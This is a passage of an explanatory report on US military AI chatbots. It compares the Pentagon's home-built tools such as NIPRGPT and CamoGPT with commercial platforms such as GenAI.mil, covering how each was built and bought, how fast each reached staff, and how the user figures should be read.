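# The Pentagon's home-built chatbots versus commercial enterprise AI tools

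## What the Pentagon built, and what replaced it

The US military has built AI chatbots for its office staff in its own laboratories and has also bought finished products from technology companies. Officials and suppliers disagree about which approach it should rely on.

In 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) opened its home-built chatbot, NIPRGPT, to staff, and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center did the same with CamoGPT. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) launched GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial chatbots to the whole department. The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down within the month. Companies had also supplied parts of the home-built chatbots, so the change was less of a break than the labels "home-built" and "commercial" suggest.

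### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot has three layers, each of which can have a different owner. The language model produces the text. The platform is the software people use to access the model, including the login page, chat window and file storage. The hosting layer is the computers that run both.

NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and GenAI.mil all offered retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model answer from uploaded documents even if they were not in its training data. When a staff member uploads a long travel regulation, for example, the platform checks the person's identity, stores the file and splits it into searchable passages. When the person asks for a summary, the platform finds the passages that best match the request and sends them to the model along with it. The model then writes its answer from those passages.

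Capt. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on CamoGPT, explained in WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials* that the method returns more detail when a question is close to the concepts in a document. A request that only asks for a summary gives the search little to match, so a platform may do better to send the model the whole text or work through it in parts.

A published travel regulation raises no secrecy problem, but many other office documents do. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that rules require officials to protect, such as the technical design of NIPRGPT. Before staff may use a system for such material, a responsible official must formally accept the security risk of running it, a decision called an authority to operate (ATO). The Pentagon also grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may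 hold, and Impact Level 5 (IL5) is its highest grade for sensitive unclassified data.

### From a ban to two prototypes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Pentagon's central response was to set up a study group. On 10 August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central office for adopting AI. (The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).) In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hicks gave the task force the job of developing, evaluating, recommending and monitoring uses of generative AI across the department.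 She set it five objectives:

- speed up promising projects;
- draw scattered efforts into one community;
- assess solutions across doctrine, training, staffing, facilities and policy;
- educate the workforce in responsible use;
- coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners, companies, universities and civil society.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Launches New NIPRGPT Generative AI Tool* reports that by that November, Hicks could cite more than 180 possible uses, from debugging software to summarising documents.

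While the task force worked, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, barred staff from using public chatbots on government computers until her office approved them, as KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* reported. In her memo, dated 29 September 2023, she cited "data aggregation risks", the danger that individually harmless facts reveal something sensitive once a system gathers them in one place. She was also concerned about cybersecurity, data handling and procurement rules, according to Stars and Stripes (2023), yet in the same memo she predicted that the technology "will undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce".

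The order was therefore a pause, and it did not reduce demand. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that leaders worried troops would put sensitive data into unauthorised systems if they had no approved one. The Air Force responded with NIPRGPT, which opened on 10 June 2024 and takes its name from NIPRNet, the military network for unclassified work on which it ran. Anyone could register with a Common Access Card, the smart identity card that service members, civilian employees and contractors carry.

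In its launch announcement, the Air Force Research Laboratory presented NIPRGPT as an "experimental bridge" and suggested correspondence, background papers and code as first uses. Alexis Bonnell, the laboratory's chief information officer, said that larger commercial tools were still "navigating our intense security parameters" and that staff could build their skills in the meantime. Collen Roller, who led the project, also hoped that companies would test their products against the laboratory's systems and security procedures so that the Air Force could make better purchases later, according to heise's *NIPRGPT*. AFCEA's *Air Force Enables ‘Responsible’ Experimenting With Generative AI* reported that officials at the launch briefing declined to commit to any one model or vendor. NIPRGPT's sponsors thus saw it as a stopgap until commercial products arrived, rather than as a rival to them.

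NIPRGPT grew out of Dark Saber, a software platform that AFRL's Information Directorate in Rome, New York, uses to help service members write and deploy applications. GovCIO Media & Research's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs* quotes Roller as saying of the team, "We're literally three guys." The three had built around a dozen web applications and worked closely with Platform One and Cloud One, which Roller described as larger software factories. They expected only colleagues at the laboratory to use NIPRGPT and were shocked when staff from across the department signed up. US Central Command, which was then dealing with the Israel-Hamas war, used the code to build its own version, CENTGPT, for classified networks. CENTGPT helped programmers a great deal, but generic summaries were less useful than the command had hoped.

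Roller's team did not train a model. According to a June 2024 report on Nordot, AFRL was running open-source models, which anyone may download, on its own computers and did not use what staff typed to refine the answers.

NIPRGPT's security status seems to have risen over time. An undated entry on Tradewinds, CDAO's marketplace for AI products, lists it at Impact Level 4, one step below IL5, and restricts it to research, experimentation and related support. By July 2025 it had an authority to operate and an IL5 rating, and staff could use it for operational work, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). The Air Force still barred export-controlled data, health records and any information that identifies a person, even if unclassified. Staff could enter the travel regulation, for example, but not a list of named travellers.

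Accounts of CamoGPT's beginnings differ by a few months. Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, writes that the Army started development in autumn 2023 and deployed the tool in spring 2024, whereas WIRED dates the prototype to June 2024. Comanse describes a small team of three active-duty service members, four contracted software developers and a contracted technical lead. Some of the soldiers came through an Army programme that sends them to Carnegie Mellon University for a master's degree in AI and then places them in the Integration Center's incubator.

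"Our team does not train LLMs," Doyle told Comanse. The team hosted open-source large language models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral. CamoGPT was running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B when WIRED wrote about it in 2025. Eric Schmitz, who led the center's operations and intelligence portfolio, called the model "expendable", meaning that the team would replace it when a better one appeared.

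The Army's own work therefore went into the platform. According to Tradewinds, it could search uploaded documents, let colleagues share prompts and files, answer questions about a spreadsheet and run small tools that users defined. It held an IL5 authorisation for CUI and, according to Comanse, could also process classified data on SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network. Even so, Col. Isaac Faber, a former director of the center, told an audience that CamoGPT was "not an enterprise or fielded solution". He described it as a way to find out what soldiers would do with such a tool.

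### The turn to commercial products

Both prototypes were running when the Pentagon released Task Force Lima's findings in December 2024. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes many uses for generative AI, in operations as well as administration, and a long list of obstacles. Models invented facts, and the methods for testing them were limited. Even the most advanced pilots lacked computing power. Procurement rules were designed for hardware, and network approvals could not keep pace with the technology.

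The task force recommended both buying commercial AI and expanding the Pentagon's own chatbots. It wanted the Pentagon to "leverage commercial solutions and talent" and reserve its own research for military tasks that commercial products could not handle. It also wanted CDAO to scale NIPRGPT and CamoGPT faster, so that staff would have an alternative to less secure commercial services, where they might spill sensitive information. The two recommendations are consistent if the home-built tools were a stopgap, as the summary's wording suggests. It calls them "experimental platforms" and recommends that the Pentagon make sure it can license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

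CDAO closed the task force that month and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which was to carry out what the task force had recommended. CDAO ran the cell in partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* defines the cell's purpose as accelerating and scaling the deployment of new AI tools, including frontier models, in areas the task force had identified. These included military areas such as operational planning, logistics and intelligence, and ordinary business functions such as finance, human resources, legal analysis and procurement.

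The cell started with $100 million, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) broke down as follows:

- $40 million in grants to small and non-traditional companies;
- $35 million for four pilots of frontier models, two in support of frontline operations and two in back-office work;
- $20 million for four testing environments, one each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle;
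- $5 million for existing exercises in which military commands try out new AI tools.

Most of the money in that breakdown was for testing what companies offered. Neither NIPRGPT nor CamoGPT appears in it, although the task force had just recommended scaling them up.

Five months later, in May 2025, the Army launched a product it had bought for its own use, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. It had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks a month earlier. The Workspace is a subscription service from a company called Ask Sage that gives staff access to many developers' models in one place. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) lists OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud, Amazon's Bedrock service, Mistral, Google's Gemini and several open-source models. It also lists "LLM3A.3.3", presumably Llama 3.3, possibly because the Army used the Workspace to write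 the announcement. By January 2026 the Workspace offered more than 23 models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026), and CamoGPT had gone back to being a research tool.

GenAI.mil extended the commercial approach to the entire department. The Rapid Capabilities Cell, by then part of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, drove the launch. The site opened with one product, Google Cloud's Gemini for Government, which CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) presents as the first of several. Gemini was cleared for CUI at IL5, as NIPRGPT had been. It could also check its answers against Google Search, whereas CamoGPT had no internet access when Comanse wrote about it. The announcement says this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (invented facts) but gives no measurement.

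The Pentagon took months to add more suppliers to GenAI.mil. It said on 9 February 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. But officials did not announce until 31 August that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Gemini on the site, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's Claude, which DefenseScoop had also expected, was not included. The magazine's February article describes GenAI.mil as the only approved AI platform, which seems to conflict with the Army's decision to keep both CamoGPT and the Workspace.

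### Who owned each layer

The travel regulation passes through different hands in each of the four tools.

| Tool | Model | Platform | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Open-source models at launch; later models undisclosed | AFRL, with commercial components | AFRL at launch; later arrangements undisclosed |
| CamoGPT | Open-source models from Meta, Google, Mistral and others | The Army, with contracted developers | The Army |
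| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | More than 23 models from several companies | Ask Sage | The Army's cArmy cloud, with links to outside model services |
| GenAI.mil | Google's Gemini; later also Grok and ChatGPT | The companies' products, behind a Pentagon site | Google Cloud for Gemini |

NIPRGPT is the hardest to classify. Roller describes it as code written by three government employees. But DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that, shortly before the tool closed, an Air Force spokesperson described it as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with AFRL. The two descriptions may apply to different periods. An internal memo tied the closing date to the end of "the current contract", so at least one company was being paid to work on it by 2025.

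The Air Force never published the list of models either. Air & Space Forces Magazine says they reportedly included Gemini and Claude. If so, the tool had changed a good deal since its launch, because customers cannot freely download those models as they can Meta's Llama. AFRL would have needed an arrangement with a supplier, and a staff member's regulation might have gone to the same Google model that GenAI.mil later offered.

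The government's share is clearer with CamoGPT. The Army controlled the platform and the hosting but used an outside model. Doyle's team wanted the Army to have its own model, which would recognise its acronyms and draw on its doctrine. One appeared in August 2026, but a company, EdgeRunner AI, made it. According to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, the company took an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and trained it further on Army data, including some from CamoGPT. The resulting model, EdgeRunner-Camo, cut error rates by up to 37% on six Army benchmarks that the partners created for the project. It runs on local machines with no connection to an outside cloud.

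The Army runs less of the Workspace itself. Its own cloud hosts the platform, but Ask Sage supplies the software, and a request to one of OpenAI's models would presumably travel on to Microsoft's government cloud. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon owns the site and decides which products appear there, while Google supplies nearly everything that processes the regulation after it is uploaded. Staff have had less need to upload regulations since June 2026, when CDAO retired GAMECHANGER, its own search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and began moving the collection into GenAI.mil. CDAO (2026) announced that staff would search it there first through Google's Gemini Enterprise.

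## The case for building and the case for buying

Hardly anyone in this debate wants the Pentagon to train its own frontier model. The dispute is mostly about the platform, and people defend a government-built one for different reasons. AFRL wanted one until companies could supply something better. The Army and the Coast Guard want one for work that a general product does badly. Some outside critics want the government to permanently keep the skill of building its own tools, whichever chatbot office staff use.

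### A place to practise

Alexis Bonnell wanted staff to practise on NIPRGPT while commercial products cleared security review, because learning to get good answers was "not instant perfection", as she put it in the Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement. The Air Force also planned to measure how much computing the tool used and how well it met security rules, and to use the findings in talks with vendors.

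Five months later Amanda Bullock, AFRL's artificial intelligence lead, more bluntly called NIPRGPT "at its heart, a research experiment" in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot* and hoped that commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. She thought it was valuable because people felt safe experimenting with it and would therefore be prepared when commercial products arrived. Most used it to summarise documents, draft them or write code, and some of those writing code were pilots. Some users asked for their own copy of NIPRGPT, and she recalled the team's response as "Oh, do we really?" When users wanted better features, her team told them that a commercial partner or small business already sold what they needed.

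Even officials who moved away from NIPRGPT accept much of this. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, called it "great for training" after his service blocked it. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who now directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using it was like training on a simulator with some live data. The Air Force, which sponsored NIPRGPT, also credits it with shaping the requirements and guardrails for what followed, but gives no examples.

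This argument for building gives no reason to keep a government-built tool once a commercial one has cleared review. It also assumes that nothing suitable was on sale in June 2024, which at least one vendor disputes.

People also come to depend on tools meant to be temporary. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes how Space Force acquisition staff used NIPRGPT to define a standard workflow, with spreadsheet templates and instructions for different groups. The company Legion Intelligence announced, apparently in autumn 2025, that it would launch software agents on the tool, according to Intelligence Community News' *Legion Intelligence to launch on NIPRGPT*. Then the Air Force closed it. DefenseScoop reported that users had three weeks and little guidance on moving their data and workflows elsewhere. They kept their skills but had to move or abandon what they had built.

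### Work that a general chatbot does badly

The Army had a different reason for keeping CamoGPT in January 2026. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the tool had caught on because the Army had no service-wide platform at the time. Soldiers can still use it to get answers drawn from Army doctrine and training material. Developers use it to test agentic AI, meaning systems that use software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. The Army intends to move what works into the products soldiers use every day. Thousands of people were reportedly still using the research tool daily.

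Of these two uses, testing seems the better reason to own a platform. Any chatbot with retrieval, including GenAI.mil, can answer from Army doctrine once someone uploads it, and even the model trained on Army data came from a company, EdgeRunner AI. Experimental agents are harder to outsource because the Army has to test them on a platform that its own developers can inspect, change and occasionally break. A supplier is unlikely to allow that on a service with more than a million users.

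The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security but works on Pentagon networks, is making the same bet with a prototype called Ask Hamilton. Cmdr. Jonathan White, who heads the service's cloud, data and AI branch, wants it to serve each of the Coast Guard's 11 statutory missions, which include search and rescue, drug interdiction and port security, rather than be "a generic chatbot." In DefenseScoop's *Coast Guard hustling to refine and scale genAI ‘Ask Hamilton’ prototype* (2026), he said engineers could use such a tool to check ship drawings against Coast Guard and Navy requirements, a job that now takes a huge team. Marine inspectors could ask a chatbot about the law instead of carrying printed copies aboard.

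White expected GenAI.mil to merge with the tool his team was building, Ask Hamilton, rather than compete with it. Until his team finished, he said, GenAI.mil would "satiate the appetite" for AI. After the merger, staff would no longer have to work out whether Gemini or something else suited a task. Ask Hamilton would appear inside whatever application they already had open, and commercial models might do the work in the background. The Coast Guard would own the interface and the records behind the answers and rent everything else, including the models.

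So far the difficulty has been delivery. Coast Guard officials had the idea years ago, but nobody in the service then had the expertise to build it. In January 2026 White's team planned to have Ask Hamilton in full production within the year. On 21 July, *AI tools update* (2026), published on the service's news site, MyCG, still listed it as coming soon. By then staff could use Gemini through GenAI.mil, Microsoft's Copilot and DHSChat, a chatbot for sensitive material. Gemini's Agent Designer also let people who could not code build their own agents, so the general product was starting to cover specialist uses.

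In the memo closing NIPRGPT, the Air Force conceded that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need" and said that its data and AI office was looking for gaps. It did not say whether government developers or another supplier would fill them.

### Keeping the skill in government

During the Second World War, government planners set prices and decided who received scarce materials. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins argue that from the late 1970s onward, government outsourced the development of technology and lost much of its own ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to bring faster and cheaper innovation, but after the Cold War the industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms and costs did not fall.

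They see AI as the latest case, writing that the military is mostly "renting access" to it and so has limited ability to control or oversee the models and the data that feed them. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir, a data analytics company, owns it and licenses it back to the military. Fortune (2026) published a similar complaint, that the Pentagon buys access to AI while private companies keep control of training, testing and further development.

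Toh and Mullins want government to rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, above all the data systems. They acknowledge that this will be inefficient at first and cost money upfront. They still support buying, and think that buying done well can save money and free government resources for core defence work.

Their case is strongest for targeting and intelligence, where a bad output can kill someone. It does not show that AFRL should have kept a chatbot for drafting memos. But their point about data also applies to office work. CDAO's decision to move its policy library into GenAI.mil, for example, made the department a little more dependent on Google for finding its own rules.

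Contracts might provide some of the same control without ownership. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* proposes that for mission-critical AI the government keep the contractual and technical power to stop a system, freeze an approved version, go back to an earlier one, and carry on essential work if the relationship with the vendor fails. Toh and Mullins could fairly answer that somebody in government must be able to tell when a new version is worse and to run the fallback, which are the skills they want to rebuild.

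In *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, Green (2026), an Army acquisition officer, questions whether the upfront cost of building is still high. He thinks the government should buy models and computing, because the armed services cannot match what investors put into the leading AI companies. But he would have the government's own developers write nearly all its applications, now that AI agents can do much of the coding. In an Army pilot, he built a collection of about 60,000 pages' worth of acquisition laws, policies and regulations that AI agents can search. This took him two weekends, compared with an estimated year or more for a team of four. He then handed the project to a colleague who had not worked on it but could follow its plain-English documentation.

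That is close to what an office chatbot does with a travel regulation, so the example is fair. But it is a single prototype by an enthusiast, and he derived the comparison from a standard cost formula rather than from a real team. Green concedes that software for wide use still needs experienced developers, human review at critical points and firm limits on what agents may touch. He also complains that government developers can wait 6 to 18 months for security authorisation, which faster coding does not shorten.

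### Why pay to build it again?

Garciga thinks officials overestimate how unusual their problem is. Banks, health care providers and drug manufacturers also have a legal duty to know how software uses their data and who can see it, he told Breaking Defense in *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*. Companies have therefore already done a lot of work on security and on the record-keeping the Army needs to answer Freedom of Information Act requests. He sees no need for taxpayers to fund the same work again.

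The comparison holds for the kind of duty involved, but less well for the approval process. A product that satisfied a bank still had to pass the Pentagon's own review, and that delay was Bonnell's only reason for a bridge. Buying still left the Army with work. Its software suppliers were each adding generative AI in their own way, so Garciga's office was renegotiating service agreements to keep Army data secure, though he said, "I'm sure we're going to miss some things."

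Federal purchasing policy favours buying. According to a DefenseScoop commentary, *What happens inside the Pentagon is special* (2026), officials who believe that no commercial product will do must document market research proving it, and must take reasonable modifications into account. Green describes the defense secretary's acquisition reform of November 2025 similarly, as a policy of buying first, modifying if necessary, and developing only if both fail. AFRL could reply that NIPRGPT was research and not a way of meeting a settled requirement, but that position became harder to defend once hundreds of thousands of people had used the tool.

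Pentagon leaders have the simpler aim of giving the entire workforce frontier models quickly. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said there was "no prize for second place" in AI, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that GenAI.mil was a giant step toward "mass AI adoption", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. OpenAI, which had a commercial interest, argued in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that people who defend the country should have the best tools available.

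A government-built platform can also connect to frontier models, as NIPRGPT reportedly did, so access to those models doesn't settle who should own the platform. Joshua Marcuse makes a more specific argument in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wants "commercial parity", meaning that government staff get the same product as the public at the same time. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to consumers and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. A year earlier, he writes, many vendors planned to charge the government for upgrades, if they planned to provide them at all.

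Marcuse is director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, so he is praising his employer's work. His evidence is also a single release by one company, whereas officials announced ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil more than six months after promising it. Still, he recommends adding new features, data connections and model upgrades every month, and a small laboratory would struggle to match that pace. NIPRGPT began as the work of three people.

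### The vendors' complaint

While NIPRGPT was running, some AI companies argued that the Air Force was wasting time and money on it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One critic was Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage and the Air Force's first chief software officer. *Nicholas Chaillan* (Edwards, 2025) quotes a commentary from that March in which he argued that Part 12 of the federal acquisition rules directs agencies to buy commercial products rather than build their own. Start-ups spend heavily on what the Pentagon says it needs, he wrote, "only to get burned" when an agency decides to build. He added that an inferior in-house tool could set back the whole technology and push staff towards unauthorised ones.

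Chaillan had an obvious stake in the answer. NIPRGPT was free to its users and competed with his product, and two months later the Army launched its Workspace on his platform. He may still be right about start-ups, but his stake is a reason to ask for figures. He gave none in a second commentary, Nextgov's *AI.gov* (2025), where he attacked a chatbot planned by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. He wrote that in-house software often costs more than a licence and arrives with half the features. The planned tool would have offered a chat assistant and a connection to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, roughly what Ask Sage offers.

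Air Force leaders feared that staff would use unauthorised public chatbots if they had no approved one. Chaillan feared they would also do so if the approved one was poor. Both could be right, depending on how poor the tool is. Not every company shared his hostility. NIPRGPT gave Legion Intelligence a way to reach customers, and Bullock's team was sending users to small businesses.

### Buyers against buyers

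If the Pentagon buys commercial tools, it must still decide which companies to buy from. GenAI.mil brings in the large model companies directly, which leaves little need for firms like Ask Sage that sell access to those companies' models through their own platforms.

Chaillan was fighting direct deals before GenAI.mil existed. In August 2025 Ask Sage filed two protests with the Government Accountability Office, which hears challenges to federal contracts, over GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025) reports his claims that the deals fell short of federal security requirements, broke pricing and competition rules, and would lead to vendor lock-in, a dependence on one supplier that makes switching slow or expensive.

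GenAI.mil threatened Chaillan more directly. On 10 November 2025 BigBear.ai, a defence contractor, announced that it would buy Ask Sage for $250 million, and GenAI.mil opened 29 days later. By February Chaillan was BigBear's chief technology officer and was calling the launch "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic" on LinkedIn. Koppelman and Spendley quote the remark in *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, published by Hunterbrook Media. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund was betting that BigBear's shares would fall, so both the publisher and Chaillan had money at stake.

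His complaint about the design is more useful than his insults. He wrote that GenAI.mil gave people "a tabbed interface" and that they had to start again whenever they switched models. Someone who had spent an hour working through a regulation with Gemini would have to set the task up again to ask ChatGPT.

Green, who has no product to sell, would also avoid buying models directly. He recommends gateway services, which connect customers to many companies' models through one access point, with common monitoring and pricing. They cost extra, and he regards the premium as insurance against choosing the wrong model. Buying directly avoids the premium and may bring new features sooner, because no intermediary has to add them first. Green's proposal would not necessarily help Chaillan, however, because Green would have government developers build the applications that use the gateway.

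### Who should own the platform, and for how long

AFRL and the Army's leadership disagreed less than the Army's ban on NIPRGPT suggests. Bullock expected to move her users to commercial products, and Garciga decided in April 2025 that the experimental period was over. Neither Bonnell nor Bullock had set a date or performance standard for switching from NIPRGPT to commercial products, so each service could decide for itself when to switch.

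The deeper disagreement is about what government should own once a good commercial product exists. White would have it keep the interface that Coast Guard personnel use, and Green would have it keep nearly all the applications. Toh and Mullins care most about the underlying data systems. Marcuse would have the department run a shared portal and rent most of the technology behind it, while Chaillan would sell the department the portal too.

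## Speed and cost: what the record shows

Marcuse argued that buying gets new models to Pentagon staff quickly, and Chaillan argued that in-house software often costs more than a licence. The dates support part of Marcuse's argument. Chaillan's claim is much harder to check, because the Pentagon has published many user counts and contract ceilings but very little about what either kind of chatbot costs to run.

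### Getting a first chatbot to staff

Building in-house was faster at the start. NIPRGPT opened on 10 June 2024, about a year and a half after OpenAI released ChatGPT. GenAI.mil, the department-wide commercial service, opened 547 days later, so anyone who waited for it waited about twice as long.

AFRL's practical lead was probably smaller, because NIPRGPT began as a tool for research and experimentation. The earliest firm date for its operational use is July 2025, five months before GenAI.mil. The Pentagon could also have bought a tool sooner, since the Army launched its Workspace on Ask Sage's commercial platform in May 2025, seven months before GenAI.mil.

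Much of the 547 days passed before the Pentagon signed its main contracts with the model companies. CDAO reached a deal with OpenAI in June 2025 and similar ones with Google, xAI and Anthropic some weeks later, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). Google's product was on staff computers about five months after that. The decision to buy seems to have been the slow part, although Google may have begun adapting its product for military use before it had the contract.

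Three people could write a chatbot quickly, but they lacked the hardware to run it for everyone. In November 2024 Amanda Bullock of AFRL told DefenseScoop that neither the military's own supercomputers nor its commercial vendors had the capacity her team needed. She said Congress had not planned for a technology that arrived so fast. The team had to switch to a modular design that could shift work between government and commercial machines.

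GenAI.mil handled its first rush of users better. In *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the Department of War reported no downtime in the first two months. But in June 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was worried about capacity. He wanted more of it for harder tasks, and for secret and top-secret work that cannot run on an ordinary commercial cloud.

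### The wait for ChatGPT and Grok

Adding more companies to GenAI.mil took longer than officials had suggested. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 without giving a date. In June an OpenAI employee promised it for "early July", according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). Staff got it on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that work on a version for controlled unclassified information had begun only in February, and months of security testing followed.

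Grok took longer still, although some reports put it on the site much earlier. Breaking Defense wrote in February that the Pentagon had added Grok on 22 December. The Department of War's release from that day, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, announced an agreement and gave early 2026 as the target for a first deployment. In February DefenseScoop still described Grok as planned. The Department of War announced on 31 August that it had launched Grok that day, 252 days after it announced the agreement.

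### What "model parity" requires

These delays look bad beside an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave in January 2026. Sean Courtney, a Navy officer, calls it a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" in the Naval Postgraduate School paper *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, but the order's wording is looser. In the AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), Hegseth told CDAO to agree with vendors on a delivery schedule that "enables" the Pentagon to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also made this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

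CDAO must therefore make 30-day updates possible, but Hegseth did not order it to install every new model within 30 days. He also set no deadline for bringing a new company onto GenAI.mil, so ChatGPT's 203 days and Grok's 252 did not break the order.

The version of ChatGPT that staff received is a fairer test. It ran on 5.4 Terra when OpenAI's latest model was 5.6 Terra, though a person familiar with the work told Vincent that 5.6 Terra would follow soon. Defense One reported that OpenAI had put both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Amazon's Bedrock service by mid-June. If 5.4 Terra belongs to the same generation as GPT-5.4, Pentagon staff started on a model that was at least ten weeks old, GPT-5.5 had been on sale for about as long, and OpenAI missed the 30-day mark at launch.

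Google had met it easily in May with its same-day release of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Evidently, a supplier already on the site can update its models quickly, and the long wait comes when a new supplier joins. This supports Marcuse's case for commercial parity, but it also gives Google an advantage over competitors still trying to join.

A government-built platform does not have to be slow to change models either. The CamoGPT team hosted open-source models and could replace one without waiting for a supplier to prepare a military version. But the Army has not published a log of when it replaced models, and the Air Force never published a list of NIPRGPT's models, so outsiders cannot tell how far either platform lagged behind the newest releases.

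### How many people use them

The Pentagon and the Air Force have released a series of user counts, and they do not all measure the same thing:

- Over 700,000 people across the Pentagon used NIPRGPT at some point during its 18 months, an Air Force spokesperson told DefenseScoop.
- GenAI.mil had 1.1 million "unique users" after about two months, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.
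- By late April it had 1.2 million "discrete users", as an official told DefenseScoop (2026).
- By late June over 1.6 million personnel had used it, by the Department of War's count.
- On 2 July the total was almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.
- In September it had more than 2 million users in a single week, as reported by Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

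Apart from the weekly one, these figures are best read as running totals. They can only go up, and they include people who logged in once and never returned.

Some officials have made GenAI.mil's user totals sound like counts of regular users. On 12 June Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). If he meant GenAI.mil, that would mean nearly everyone who had ever tried the site was using it daily.

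The number of prompts makes it very unlikely that 1.5 million people use the site every day. CDO Magazine (2026) relayed a count from Michael's office of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per person since December, or roughly 350,000 a day across the department. If 1.5 million people each asked just one question a day, daily traffic would be more than four times that average. Michael also put the number of "AI users" in December at 80,000, although over 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT alone. He may have been comparing a daily figure with a cumulative one.

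The September figure is also hard to reconcile with the others. On 31 August the Department of War said that GenAI.mil had "onboarded" over 1.7 million people since its launch. To reach 2 million users in one week of September, the site needed about 300,000 new ones even if every earlier user returned that week, and more if some did not. ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted many new users. Officials may also have changed how they count, for example by adding up the users of three separate products. The same week, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported a smaller number that may be a better measure of regular work use, depending on how much use makes someone a power user.

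Even with generous allowances for all this, GenAI.mil spread much faster than NIPRGPT. It gained about 550,000 users a month in its first two months, while NIPRGPT gained an average of about 39,000 a month.

GenAI.mil also had strong backing from leaders. On launch day a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on government computers, and posters of Hegseth followed. He told all staff to log in, learn to use the site and make it part of their work at once, according to the Air Force's Personnel Center. The Navy made GenAI.mil its mandated platform. Nobody ordered staff to use NIPRGPT, which AFRL described as an experiment and the Army blocked in April 2025. When NIPRGPT closed, its users needed a replacement. GenAI.mil's growth shows the effect of giving all staff a chatbot and telling them to use it. Leaders could have done the same with a government-built chatbot if they had found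 the computing power.

In a January memo, Hegseth told CDAO to develop measures of usage and "mission impact", and said that decisions on which AI tools to fund or retire should rest mainly on them. Usage is much easier to count than mission impact, and a programme that depends on the count has a strong incentive to report the largest figure available.

### Whether the work got better

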